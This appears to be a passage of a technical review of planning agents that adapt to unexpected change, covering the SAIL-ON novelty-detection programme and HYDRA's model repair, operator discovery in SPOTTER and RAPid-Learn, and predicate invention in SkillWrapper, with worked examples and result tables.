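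Training can produce the same passivity. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when a policy learned only from penalties, its task success fell to zero in every run. The paper calls this the inaction trap and recommends keeping a reward for task completion as the main learning signal.

Inaction can also be dangerous. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) judges each action by comparing its result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing is therefore never penalized, even if a pan is catching fire in front of the agent. The cautious door operator has the same weakness. A robot carrying a fire extinguisher would find no plan for opening the door, because the gripper was empty in both recorded uses. If Stern and Juba's drug-delivering robots find no safe plan, the patient goes untreated.

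Asking a person is often the best option, but an agent has to recognize when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents on examples of what not to do. None of the trained versions learned to ask when a test task left it unclear which contact the user meant.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes a compromise for robots whose planner is a language model. The robot may try a reversible action on an unproven assumption, because a failure only wastes some time and reveals the mistake. It may carry out an irreversible action only if measurements confirm all of the preconditions, and some actions also need permission. The paper's proof holds for any planner, even one that hallucinates facts about the world, but it assumes that the operators and the list of irreversible actions are correct. At the laboratory, removing the hinges would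 probably count as reversible because the robot can screw them back on, even though it cannot return the germs to the room.

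## Detecting that the world no longer fits the model, 2019 to 2023

A model can also become wrong after an agent has used it successfully for a long time. Stern and Juba's guarantee holds only while actions keep working as they did in the records. If someone fits a new lock to the store-room door overnight and nobody tells the robot, it has to notice by itself. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on this problem called SAIL-ON. In the programme's scenario, an agent that already performs a task well meets an unannounced change in its environment. It should notice the change, characterise it (work out what is different) and recover its performance with little new experience.

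### Defining and measuring novelty

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". The same change can therefore be a novelty for one agent and not for another. A novelty also has to last, so a gripper that slips now and then does not count.

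*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) looks back at the programme, whose final classification has eight types of novelty. The paper illustrates them with changes to chess. The board might gain extra columns, for instance, or all pieces might move forward one square every three turns. Ten teams built agents, and six other teams tested them with novelties they kept secret. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly agent whose developers did not know exactly which changes it had faced. Holder and colleagues consider the secrecy essential, but concede that it makes the results hard for reviewers to verify.

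Each trial is a series of games. The novelty arrives after a number of games that the agent does not know, and stays until the end. A baseline agent without any means of adapting plays the same games. The main measures are:

- *Correctly detected trials*: the share of trials in which the agent reports a novelty after it has arrived and not before.
- *False positives*: the share of trials in which the agent reports a novelty too early.
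- *Detection delay*: the number of changed games before the report, averaged over the correctly detected trials.
- *Novelty reaction performance*: the agent's performance after the change, divided by the baseline's performance before it.
- *Performance task improvement*: the agent's performance after the change, divided by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's performance after it.

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 40% afterwards, while the agent wins 60% afterwards. The reaction performance is 60/80 = 0.75, so the agent has not fully recovered. The task improvement is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean that the agent matched the baseline.

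The share of correctly detected trials can be misleading on its own, because a random alarm can count as a correct detection. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues removed a partly random detector from their agent for an Angry Birds game, which reduced its false positives but also its correctly detected trials. Suppose an alarm goes off at random in 5% of games, and the novelty arrives after 7 of 30 games. The probability that the alarm stays silent before the change and goes off afterwards is 0.95⁷ × (1 − 0.95²³) ≈ 0.48. An alarm that uses no information about the world would thus "detect" the novelty in almost half of all trials and give false positives in 30%.

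### How HYDRA compares predictions with observations

One of the SAIL-ON agents was HYDRA, whose developers worked mainly at the Palo Alto Research Center. Its model is in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL for worlds that change without the agent's involvement. A PDDL+ *process* changes numerical quantities continuously, as when gravity acts on a flying ball. An *event* is a sudden change that happens as soon as its conditions hold, such as the ball hitting a wall. The agent can plan around both but cannot choose whether they happen. This is a shortened version of a process from HYDRA's model of pole balancing, where #t stands for elapsed time:

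```
(:process movement
  :precondition (and (ready) (not (total_failure)))
  :effect (and
    (increase (theta) (* #t (theta_dot)))
    (increase (theta_dot) (* #t (theta_ddot)))))
```

The pole's angle, theta, grows with its angular velocity, which in turn grows with its angular acceleration. HYDRA uses such a model in a loop:

1. It makes a plan and simulates it in the model to obtain the predicted states.
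2. It carries out the plan and records the observed states.
3. It computes an inconsistency score, C, from the distances between the two.
4. If C exceeds a threshold, it searches for changes to the model that bring the score below the threshold.
5. It plans the next game with the changed model.

With n observed states, the score is

C = (1/n) · Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖observedᵢ − predictedᵢ‖

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight because small sensor errors add up over time. Each search step raises or lowers one quantity in the model by a fixed amount. HYDRA simulates the old plan in each changed model, computes the new score, and continues from the candidate that best combines a low score with few changes.

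### A pole that falls too fast

In an invented example, a pole one metre long leans at 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, on a stationary cart. The agent's model uses 9.8 m/s² for gravity, but the actual value is now 12 m/s². If all the pole's weight is at the top, its angle after a short time t is roughly 0.1 + 0.05 · (g/ℓ) · t², where g is gravity and ℓ is the pole's length.

| Time (s) | Predicted angle | Observed angle | Difference |
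|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1049 | 0.1060 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 0.1196 | 0.1240 | 0.0044 |
| 0.3 | 0.1441 | 0.1540 | 0.0099 |
| 0.4 | 0.1784 | 0.1960 | 0.0176 |

With γ = 0.9, the score is

C = (0.9 · 0.0011 + 0.81 · 0.0044 + 0.729 · 0.0099 + 0.656 · 0.0176) / 4 ≈ 0.0058

If the threshold is 0.002, the agent starts to search. Suppose it can change gravity in steps of 1 and the pole's length in steps of 0.1:

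| Gravity | Pole length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0058 |
| 10.8 | 1.0 | 0.0032 |
| 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.0029 |
| 9.8 | 0.8 | 0.0007 |
| 11.8 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |
| 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.0000 |

No single step is enough, so the search continues from the shorter pole, which has the better score. Adding one step of gravity then gives a perfect fit. But this repair is wrong, because the pole has not shrunk and gravity is 12. The observations determine only the ratio g/ℓ, which is 12 in both the repaired model and the real world. HYDRA also has a faster search that changes only one quantity per repair, but it would wrongly stop at a pole of 0.8 metres. Either model correctly predicts how this pole falls, but would mislead the agent if someone replaced the pole with another of known length.

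In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a simpler pole-balancing task. They changed the pole's length and either gravity or the cart's mass at the same time. They give two example repairs, one that changes only the length and one that changes only gravity. The agent still returned to its best performance in about 20 games.

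### Results in three games

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* reports tests in three games. In CartPole++, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart in four directions. Science Birds is a version of Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds at pigs. PogoStick is a Minecraft task in which the agent gathers materials and makes a pogo stick. The CartPole++ tests compared the agent with a deep Q-network, which is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and with the same planner without repair.

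| Game and change | Comparison | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++, cart 10 times heavier | Planner without repair fell to about 40% of the full score and stayed low. Q-network fell to about 20% and reached about 40% after 300 games of further learning | Fell to about 40%, back to about 100% in as few as 6 games |
| CartPole++, pushes twice as strong | Planner without repair lost 80 to 90% of its score and never recovered | Full score within a couple of games |
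| Science Birds, stronger gravity | No baseline | Recovered about 20 games after the change |
| PogoStick, 2, 3 or 5 times as many logs from each source | About 10,000 points before the change | About 15,000 points, with the model corrected after one game |

HYDRA's repairs were often accurate. When the push doubled from 10 to 20 newtons, it estimated the new force at 20 or 21. The developers tested the inconsistency score only together with repair, so they report no separate detection or false-alarm rate. In CartPole++, a rise in gravity from 9.81 to 20 triggered no repair but did little harm. At a gravity of 80, HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, but no model could have helped because the pole had become uncontrollable.

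These results date from 2023 and come from an easy version of the problem. Each trial had one change, which came between games, and HYDRA repaired its model from the record of a finished game. It could adjust only the quantities its designers had listed, which for Science Birds were gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' resilience. If a storm blew the birds off course, HYDRA could adjust one of these to compensate, but it could not add wind to its model.

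### What each signal misses

An agent can look for a change in its prediction errors, in failed plans, or in objects it does not recognise.

| Signal | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Trees yield more logs than expected | An axe that the agent never picks up |
| Plan failure | The door no longer opens | Trees yield more logs, so the plan works better than expected |
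| Unfamiliar object | A new axe | A familiar bird that now flies differently |

Plan failure is the simplest signal. SPOTTER relies on it, and RAPid-Learn, another system for inventing missing actions, reacts when an action doesn't have its expected effects. The agent doesn't need detailed predictions, but it has to fail before it detects the change. A falling reward has the same drawback, and Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that it may be too late to recover by the time the reward drops.

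HYDRA also compares the points each shot earns in Science Birds with a neural network's forecast. The developers measured how well the forecast error separates changed games from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.909 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.528 for a storm and 0.536 for a new kind of block.

To find unfamiliar objects, HYDRA uses a classifier trained on the 13 known types in Science Birds. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.65, HYDRA treats the object as new. This worked on most of the new objects in the tests, but the classifier mistook a new orange bird for the familiar red one. An object can also be new without mattering. Musliner and colleagues point out that in the Minecraft task, an axe reduces the effort of cutting trees, but making one takes more effort than it saves in a game. An agent should therefore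 use an axe if it finds one, but ignore the recipe if that is all it finds.

The hardest changes to detect are those that make a better action available but leave the agent's predictions correct. Suppose the store room's side door used to be locked but is now open. A robot that always takes a longer route through the front door, and never passes the side door, has no reason to change anything, because its predictions are right, its plans succeed and it sees no unfamiliar object. HYDRA noticed the extra logs only because it was collecting logs anyway. To find the open side door, the robot would sometimes have to try an action that its model rates as worse. Hwang and Won's agents faced the same problem with actions that they wrongly expected to fail.

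### Setting the threshold

HYDRA's designers set its thresholds by hand after looking at scores from normal games. The thresholds were 0.009 for CartPole++, 10 for Science Birds and 2 for PogoStick. They can't be compared across games, because each game computes the score differently. In Science Birds, each pig whose fate differs from the prediction adds 50, so one lucky shot can exceed the threshold. HYDRA therefore waits until its prediction or reward signal has been too high in more than three games in a row.

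How much such a rule delays detection depends on how noisy the game is. Suppose, for illustration, that the score exceeds the threshold in 10% of normal games and 70% of changed games, independently each time:

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 10 games | 1.4 games |
| Four high scores in a row | about 11,000 games | 10.5 games |

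False alarms are especially harmful for an agent that repairs its own model, because it may fit a correct model to noise. But an agent that waits for more evidence after a real change keeps acting on false beliefs. How readily an agent should respond to a suspected change depends on the consequences of each mistake. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scoring system that gives an agent 1 point for completing its mission, half a point for detecting a novelty and aborting, and nothing for failing. Under this system, an agent that suspects a novelty should abort if its chance of success is below 50%.

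Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing a threshold requires some idea of what changes to expect. Their detector, for agents whose world model is a neural network, has none to set. It estimates the current state from the latest image together with the history, from each of them alone, and from neither. It reports a novelty when

D(both ‖ history) > D(both ‖ neither) − D(both ‖ image)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. The left side measures how much the image surprises an agent that knows the history. The right side measures how much better the image alone is than no information. After a change, the left side tends to rise and the right side to fall. The method outperformed an earlier detector with hand-set parameters, but it depends on good training, since a barely trained model treats everything as new. Some later coding agents use a stricter test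 and require their world model to reproduce past observations exactly.

### What followed

The lessons that Holder and colleagues draw from SAIL-ON suggest that detection matters less than the programme had assumed. Agents could recover without detecting the novelty accurately, and characterising it did not significantly help them adapt. In one Science Birds level, for example, hitting the lower pig first made a platform collapse and blocked the shot at the other pig. HYDRA moved the first target to the end of its list without identifying why this would help, and began to win some games again.

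Later work also tries to warn the agent before it acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) gives each prediction a measure of how far it is from the training data, and the planner can take this measure into account.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this question in language-model agents that type commands into a computer. They took tasks that an agent had solved, identified an assumption its solution relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder, and made that assumption false while keeping the task solvable. On 140 such tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the loss on average.

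But noticing the change was often easier than responding to it. GPT-5.5 recognised it in 80.6% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 recognised it in 80.0% but revised its strategy in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated what had already failed. Diagnosis seems to matter more here than it did in SAIL-ON, perhaps because SAIL-ON agents could try again in the next game. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of a small model's training tasks with changed ones, its success rate on new changed tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks.

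## Inventing missing actions with reinforcement learning, 2020 to 2025

HYDRA could adapt to stronger gravity by changing a number in its model, but changing numbers cannot give an agent a new action. Sarathy and colleagues built SPOTTER for tasks that require one. It plans by default and uses reinforcement learning only when its planner cannot find a plan.

In the *operator discovery problem*, the agent has a task that is solvable but not plannable with its operators O. It has to find a set of new operators O′, with an executor for each, such that a plan exists with O ∪ O′. The set of facts F stays the same, so the agent may invent actions but not predicates.

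### A ball in front of the door

SPOTTER's main puzzle takes place on a small grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. The agent and the key are in the left room, and a ball lies directly in front of the door. The low-level moves include stepping forward, turning and picking things up. The planning domain leaves out the grid cells and represents movement only as going to an object.

The planner finds no plan because going to the door requires blocked(door) to be false, and no sequence of the agent's operators makes it false. The agent has operators for picking up the ball and putting it down, but in its model, picking up the ball doesn't change blocked(door), and putting something down leaves it unknown whether a door is blocked.

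The agent now explores with low-level moves, at first almost at random. After each move, a hand-written detector translates the state of the grid into facts, and the planner checks whether a plan exists from there. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball out of the way, and the planner returns a four-step plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, and use the key.

Following this plan opens the door once. To be able to do it again, the agent works out which facts made the plan possible. It works backwards from the goal with PLANEX's rule for kernels, pre(o) ∪ (σ ∖ eff(o)), except that σ, the set of facts needed after operator o, can also contain facts that must be false. With the operators in SPOTTER's planning domain, the calculation runs as follows:

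| Step, from last to first | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|
| Use the key | locked(door), holding(key), facing(door) |
| Go to the door | locked(door), holding(key), in_room(door), not blocked(door), not obstructed |
| Pick up the key | locked(door), in_room(door), not blocked(door), hands_free, facing(key), not holding(key) |
| Go to the key | locked(door), in_room(door), not blocked(door), hands_free, not holding(key), in_room(key), facing(ball) |

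Each row becomes a subgoal, and the last one amounts to "the ball is out of the way". This last subgoal is the most general set of facts from which this particular plan works, but it still requires the agent to face the ball, only because the agent had just put the ball down when the planner found the plan.

### From a subgoal to an operator

For each subgoal, SPOTTER creates a separate learner that uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The learner stores an estimate q(s, a) of how much reward it can expect after taking move a in state s. When a move leads to state s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate:

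q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a))

The maximum is over all moves a′ available in s′. The reward is 1 if the subgoal holds and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α is 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay. All the learners train on the same exploration, so several can learn from one attempt.

The subgoal provides the effects of the new operator. To find its preconditions, SPOTTER starts from sets of facts that the planner can reach. It compares each set with the situations the learner has visited and keeps only the facts they share. If all the grid states that fit these shared facts have an average value above 0.9, the facts become a candidate set of preconditions, which SPOTTER tries to shorten further in the same way.

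The threshold of 0.9 applies to a state's estimated value, not to a success rate. If an attempt ends at the subgoal, a state n steps away has a value of at most 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which stays above 0.9 for up to 11 steps. The estimates also rise slowly: even one step from the subgoal, the estimate is 0.1 after the first success and 0.19 after the second, and it takes 22 successes to pass 0.9.

An operator can fail in some states and still pass, because the threshold applies to an average. For example, nine states with a value of 0.98 and one with 0.3 average 0.912. Stern and Juba's cautious method would never allow an action on this basis, but it also cannot invent new actions.

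### Facts that become unknown

SPOTTER adds the new operator to the planning domain with the preconditions it found and the subgoal as the operator's effects. It does not list any facts that the operator leaves unchanged, so after "move the ball away" the planner treats every fact outside the subgoal as unknown. Sarathy and colleagues leave learning which facts stay the same to future work.

This reflects the planner's uncertainty better than assuming that they all stay the same, because the planner cannot rely on a fact that the new action may have changed. But the operator does not specify which changes to expect, and the learner is not penalized for causing them. It receives the same reward whether or not it knocks over a vase, and since later rewards count for less, it prefers a short route past the vase to a longer, safer one.

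Suppose the owner has a rule that broken(vase) must stay false. The model marks this fact as unknown after the new action. A planner that requires proof that the rule holds could then never use the action, while a planner that rejects only known violations would always allow it. Neither planner can distinguish a careful way of moving the ball from a careless one. SPOTTER's model also has no predicate for the ball's position on the grid, so the planner cannot even mark the ball's final position as unknown.

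### Three puzzles and 9,049 operators

Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER on three puzzles in a row and repeated the series ten times. In the first, nothing blocks the door and planning is nearly always enough. The second is the puzzle with the ball. The third also has the ball, but the goal is a square in the far corner of the other room. SPOTTER had 10,000 attempts at each of the first and third puzzles and 20,000 at the second.

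SPOTTER learned to move the ball in the second puzzle and used the new operator in the third without further learning. The three comparison methods used Q-learning alone, two of them with SPOTTER's ready-made executors as additional actions. They took about 800,000 to 1,000,000 attempts to converge, while SPOTTER's whole series took 40,000, but they eventually earned more reward. SPOTTER's hand-made executors do not always take the shortest route, and splitting a task into subgoals can make it longer.

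The comparison also gives SPOTTER an advantage, because people had already written most of its model. The new operator also served a different goal in the third puzzle, and this result is more important than the comparison.

In a second experiment, SPOTTER continued to learn on the puzzle with the ball for 50,000 attempts. By attempt 29,500, a single learner had produced 9,049 operators. All had the same effects and underlying policy and differed only in their preconditions. Later operators made most of the earlier ones redundant, because they required only some of the same facts and so applied more widely. SPOTTER normally adds an operator as soon as it passes the threshold, so it may keep one that is much too narrow.

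These operators are also hard for a person to check. The paper's supplement shows one with more than 140 preconditions. Most of them specify which of several dozen numbered objects are in the agent's room or directly in front of the agent. The preconditions include holding(key) but not blocked(door). The agent must therefore already have the key, but the planner can use the operator even when nothing is in front of the door.

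The policy that carries out the operator covers fewer situations than the operator itself, because it is a table of values for exact grid states. It would fail in the third puzzle if the door were one cell further up or down. Sarathy and colleagues suggest learning programs instead of tables. Their search for preconditions also goes through every state, which is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

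### Replacing an action that fails

In SPOTTER's puzzle, the planner cannot find a plan at first. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) studies the other kind of impasse, in which the planner finds a plan but one of its actions no longer works. The agent acts in a 12-by-12 grid world inspired by Minecraft, where it cuts trees into logs, makes planks, sticks and a tree tap, extracts rubber, and builds a pogo stick.

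Then the rules change. In one version, the agent gets rubber only if it places the tap in front of a new kind of tree. It carries out its old plan, checks the effects of each action, and finds that extracting rubber has produced none. From then on, every attempt begins with the old plan up to the point of failure, where a neural network takes over and learns a replacement executor. The agent receives these rewards:

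- 1,000 if it achieves the effects of the failed action, or the facts that the later steps need, and a plan to the goal still exists;
- minus 350 if it achieves them but no plan to the goal exists any more, for example because it has wasted its wood on extra sticks;
- minus 1 for any other step.

Goel and colleagues guide exploration by assuming that whatever is new caused the failure. In some attempts, the planner first takes the agent to an unfamiliar object. When the agent explores, it also favours new actions and the action that failed. One version boosts these actions equally, and another gives the largest boost to those the agent has tried least.

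The following table gives the average number of steps needed to adapt, with the success rate afterwards in brackets. For comparison, the last column shows a neural network that had mastered the original task and kept training after the change.

| Change | Boost for least-tried actions | Equal boost | No guidance | Network trained on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber needs a tap placed at a new tree | 28,500 (95%) | 32,800 (93%) | 37,300 (91%) | did not converge |
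| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire, with axe and water at hand | 4,020 (97%) | 4,560 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 (95%) | 1,300 (85%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) |
| Crafting table is on fire and the agent must find water | 8,610 (98%) | 4,400 (99%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) |
| Trees no longer yield logs, but the agent can scrape planks off them | 6,820 (86%) | 2,010 (87%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) |

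In the cases where the network converged, it needed roughly 38 to 75 times as many steps as the fastest version of RAPid-Learn. Most of this advantage comes from having a plan, which limits learning to the one step that fails. Guidance matters less, since the boost for least-tried actions was faster than no guidance in only two of the five cases. Results also varied so much between runs that small differences are weak evidence.

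RAPid-Learn invents less than SPOTTER. The environment supplies the new low-level actions, such as placing a tap or spraying water, and the agent learns when to use them. It doesn't turn what it learns into an operator, so the planner keeps using the old, wrong description of extracting rubber, and the agent uses the learned replacement each time that action fails. A person reading the model would therefore not find out what the agent now does, but the agent can cope with situations its predicates cannot describe. For example, it learned to stand one cell away from the tree before placing the tap, although its model had no predicate for this.

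Repairing a plan only after it fails can also be too late. In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm that has to insert toy bricks into a tower when one of the bricks starts in the corner of a box. Once the insertion has failed, the arm can't return to a state from which it can solve the task. Their system also invents predicates for its recovery skills, so the planner can move the brick out of the corner before trying to insert it. In simulated tests with a hammer in a drawer, the system solved 96% of the new tasks after the first stage of training, compared with 1% for a method that only reacts to failures.

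### Curiosity and imagined plans

SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn both reward the agent for reaching a state from which it can plan, so it receives almost no guidance until it first reaches one by chance. In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) tried to shorten this phase for a simulated robot arm that puts a can into a bin. The arm's actions are continuous, and the agent learns two models at the same time.

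The first is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The agent receives a reward equal to the squared prediction error, ‖predicted − actual‖², so it seeks out situations it cannot yet predict. The second is a set of operators. Whenever the agent sees the facts change, it records the change as a possible operator and replaces the particular objects with variables. After picking up an apple, it can plan to pick up an orange, even if it has never picked one up.

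The agent uses these operators to make an imagined plan, such as "turn on the light, pick up the can, put it in the bin", and gives itself a reward for each milestone it reaches in order. If its average reward improves, it lowers the cost of the operators in that plan by a factor of 1.05. Otherwise it raises the cost by the same factor, so the planner gradually abandons plans that don't improve the reward.

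An action that has just failed needs extra care, because generalizing from similar actions could reintroduce the error. If the robot fails to reach a table behind a closed door, it may still use "reach" for a chair, but not for the table. It adds an operator for reaching the table only after it has done so with the door open, and the operator has the open door as a precondition.

Lorang and colleagues tested five changes with ten runs each and stopped training at a success rate of 80% or after 500,000 steps. Reinforcement learning without planning never succeeded, and neither did replanning. Lorang (2026), in *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly*, gives the results for each change:

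| Change | Success rate | Best earlier method | Steps to adapt | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 76% | 38% | 290,000 | 400,000 |
| Elevation | 100% | 88% | 98,000 | 180,000 |
| Obstacle | 71% | 65% | 385,000 | 370,000 |
| Locked door | 92% | 89% | 210,000 | 130,000 |
| Light off | 80% | 77% | 290,000 | 280,000 |

The method has a higher success rate in every case but adapts faster in only two, whereas the 2025 paper reports four. For the obstacle and the light, the difference is smaller than the 20,000 steps between evaluations, so these are practically ties. The method is clearly slower to adapt to the locked door. To open it, the arm must trigger a sensor and then push, and the agent cannot include a change in an imagined plan until it has seen that change happen. Curiosity therefore helps least with the kind of rare event that a robot outside a locked store room would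 need to discover.

Lorang and colleagues also report that their method converged 20% faster than the group's previous one, partly because it needs less computation. They point out two problems. The set of operators keeps growing, which slows planning, and the agent does not test an imagined operator in the environment before using it in a plan.

### The cost of trying things out

All three methods depend on a world that resets after every attempt. In the experiment with the can, an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so even the easiest of the five changes required at least 98 attempts, and the obstacle required at least 385. A simulator can reset that often without risk. A robot in the middle of a real task may have only one attempt, and it cannot undo damage such as a broken key.

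Random moves can damage the robot, its surroundings or people nearby, and curiosity may increase this danger because it rewards the agent for entering situations whose outcomes it cannot predict. RAPid-Learn's penalty of 350 discourages irreversible mistakes only if they prevent the agent from reaching its own goal. Other damage, such as to a neighbour's property, would carry no extra penalty. Goel and colleagues tested RAPid-Learn only in a deterministic, fully observable world and note that interactions require far more resources on a real robot. SPOTTER would also need a more robust measure of when to trust a new operator in an environment with uncertain outcomes.

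One way to reduce the number of trials is to start from actions the robot already knows. In *A Framework for Creative Problem Solving Through Action Discovery*, Gizzi, Guaman Castro and colleagues had a simulated two-armed robot cut the movements of known actions into pieces, or vary their speed and size over a fixed range. In one task, the robot had to get a block from behind a wall that was too high to reach over. The robot cut "press button" into eight pieces, found that one of them held the button down and made the block visible, and then took the block with its other hand.

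In another task, a new, lighter cover flew off the table when the robot pushed it off a cup. The designers had expected only a slower push to work. The robot most often solved the problem with a shorter push, but a faster one also worked, probably because the arm moved higher and only skimmed the cover. Such solutions are useful but hard to predict, and each failed attempt may knock something else off the table. Gizzi and colleagues call for less destructive ways to explore where trials are expensive, as in space missions.

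Li and colleagues trained their robot arm in simulation and then transferred the skill to the real arm, which avoids most of the physical risk. But the simulator has to reproduce whatever the robot is supposed to discover, so a robot can learn to turn a key this way only if someone has built a working lock into the simulator.

Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, now use a language model to propose the missing action instead of relying on chance, which they argue works poorly when movements are continuous. If a coffee pod is in a drawer and the robot has no operator for drawers, the model proposes open-drawer. The system asks the model five times and takes the most common answer. The planner then checks whether a plan would exist with this operator. If so, the language model writes three candidate reward functions,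 and reinforcement learning looks for movements that achieve the operator's effects. Finding a plan shows only that opening the drawer would help, so training is needed to show whether the robot can do it. Lu and colleagues assume that the robot's existing predicates are enough to define the missing operator, which is true for the drawer because the robot can already tell whether a container is open.

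## Inventing new state descriptions for robots, 2023 to 2026

A new operator doesn't help if the robot's predicates cannot distinguish situations where an action works from those where it fails, as with locked and unlocked doors in the first store-room model. Let α(s) be the set of facts in the robot's model when the physical situation is s. If an action works in s₁ and fails in s₂, but α(s₁) = α(s₂), any precondition holds in both situations or in neither. The model then either forbids an attempt that would work or allows one that will fail. Splitting the action into several operators doesn't help, because they all use the same facts. With a probability attached to the operator, the robot could estimate how often the store-room door opens, but it still couldn't predict which attempts will succeed.

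The robot therefore needs a new predicate, together with a classifier that determines from camera images or measured positions whether the fact holds.

### Predicates that speed up planning

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, chose new predicates by how much they help a planner. In one of their domains, a robot that stacks blocks starts with 50 to 200 demonstrations and only the predicates needed to describe goals, On and OnTable. These two predicates don't indicate whether the robot is holding a block or can grasp one.

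The planner first finds an abstract plan, such as "pick up A, put A on B", and then looks for continuous details, such as the exact grasp. If it finds none that work, it tries the next abstract plan. With good predicates, one of the first abstract plans usually works.

Measuring planning time directly would mean training neural networks and running the planner for every candidate set of predicates. Silver and colleagues instead estimate it from the demonstrations. The planner generates abstract plans, and they estimate how likely each is to work by comparing it with the demonstrated plan, then calculate the expected time until one succeeds. They search predicates drawn from a grammar for a set that minimizes this estimate. For the blocks, the search found four predicates that roughly mean "holding", "not holding", "hand empty" and "nothing above". In four robotic planning environments, the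 method outperformed six alternatives, including one that chose predicates by how accurately they predict the next state.

Under this criterion, a predicate that doesn't speed up planning has no value, even if people care about what it describes. A robot that fetches samples from a laboratory, for example, would have no reason to invent a predicate for contamination.

### One stack succeeds and another fails

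The robot in *SkillWrapper* invents a predicate only when its own attempts contradict its model. It begins with a few executors, called skills, but no predicates or operators, and it can observe whether an attempt succeeded. It groups successful attempts by their effects and makes an operator from each group. As in Stern and Juba's method, the preconditions are the facts that held before every success in the group. The robot looks for a new predicate under either of two conditions:

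1. One attempt at a skill succeeded and another failed, but the model predicts success for both.
2. A successful and a failed attempt at the same skill changed the same facts in the model.

The first condition accounts for most new predicates. The second is needed for skills that no other skill depends on, such as spreading peanut butter on bread. Without a predicate for the result, a successful spread and a failed one would look the same.

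The following pair of attempts is invented, but it fits the simulated kitchen in which the researchers tested the system:

| Attempt | Facts in the model beforehand | Camera image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack lettuce on patty | holding(lettuce) | Nothing on the patty | Success |
| Stack lettuce on patty | holding(lettuce) | A bun on the patty | Failure |

The system resolves such a contradiction in three steps:

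1. *Proposal.* GPT-5 receives the pair and proposes a predicate that would distinguish the two attempts, with a definition in words. One predicate from the kitchen is top_surface_clear, which is true of an object if nothing the robot can pick up is resting on it.
2. *Truth test.* GPT-5 judges from the recorded images whether the predicate holds for each object. It answers freely first and then summarizes the answer, because it was much less accurate when it had to use a fixed format from the start.
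3. *Scoring.* The system relearns the operators with the new predicate and counts how many recorded attempts they classify correctly. For a success, at least one operator must be applicable, and for a failure, none may be. The system keeps the predicate if the share of correct classifications exceeds 0.6 in the kitchen or 0.5 on physical robots.

Suppose the robot has tried to stack ten times. Six attempts succeeded, and the other four failed with something lying on the lower object. The old model allows all ten attempts, so it is correct for only six. Adding top_surface_clear makes the model correct for all ten, provided the images are read correctly.

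If GPT-5 misreads the image before one success and reports an object that isn't there, the surface appears to have been covered all along, so that success seems to have had a different effect from the other five. The system creates a separate operator for it, which requires the lower object to be covered. That was also true in all four failures, so the operator allows them, and the score drops back to 0.6. The system guards against this by discarding operators based on very few attempts, which would raise the score to 0.9.

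As printed in the paper, the algorithm compares the score with a fixed threshold rather than with the old model's score. If eight of ten attempts succeed, even a useless predicate scores 0.8 and passes. One superfluous predicate, for being on the cutting board, split the data into such small groups that the operators acquired irrelevant preconditions.

The kitchen tests consisted of 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones with solutions of up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones, for which the planner should find no plan. The table gives averages over several runs:

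| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillWrapper* | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Operators written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| The simulator's own predicates, no invention | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 proposes predicates from all images at once | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| ViLa, a language model that chooses each next action | 46.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Random exploration | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

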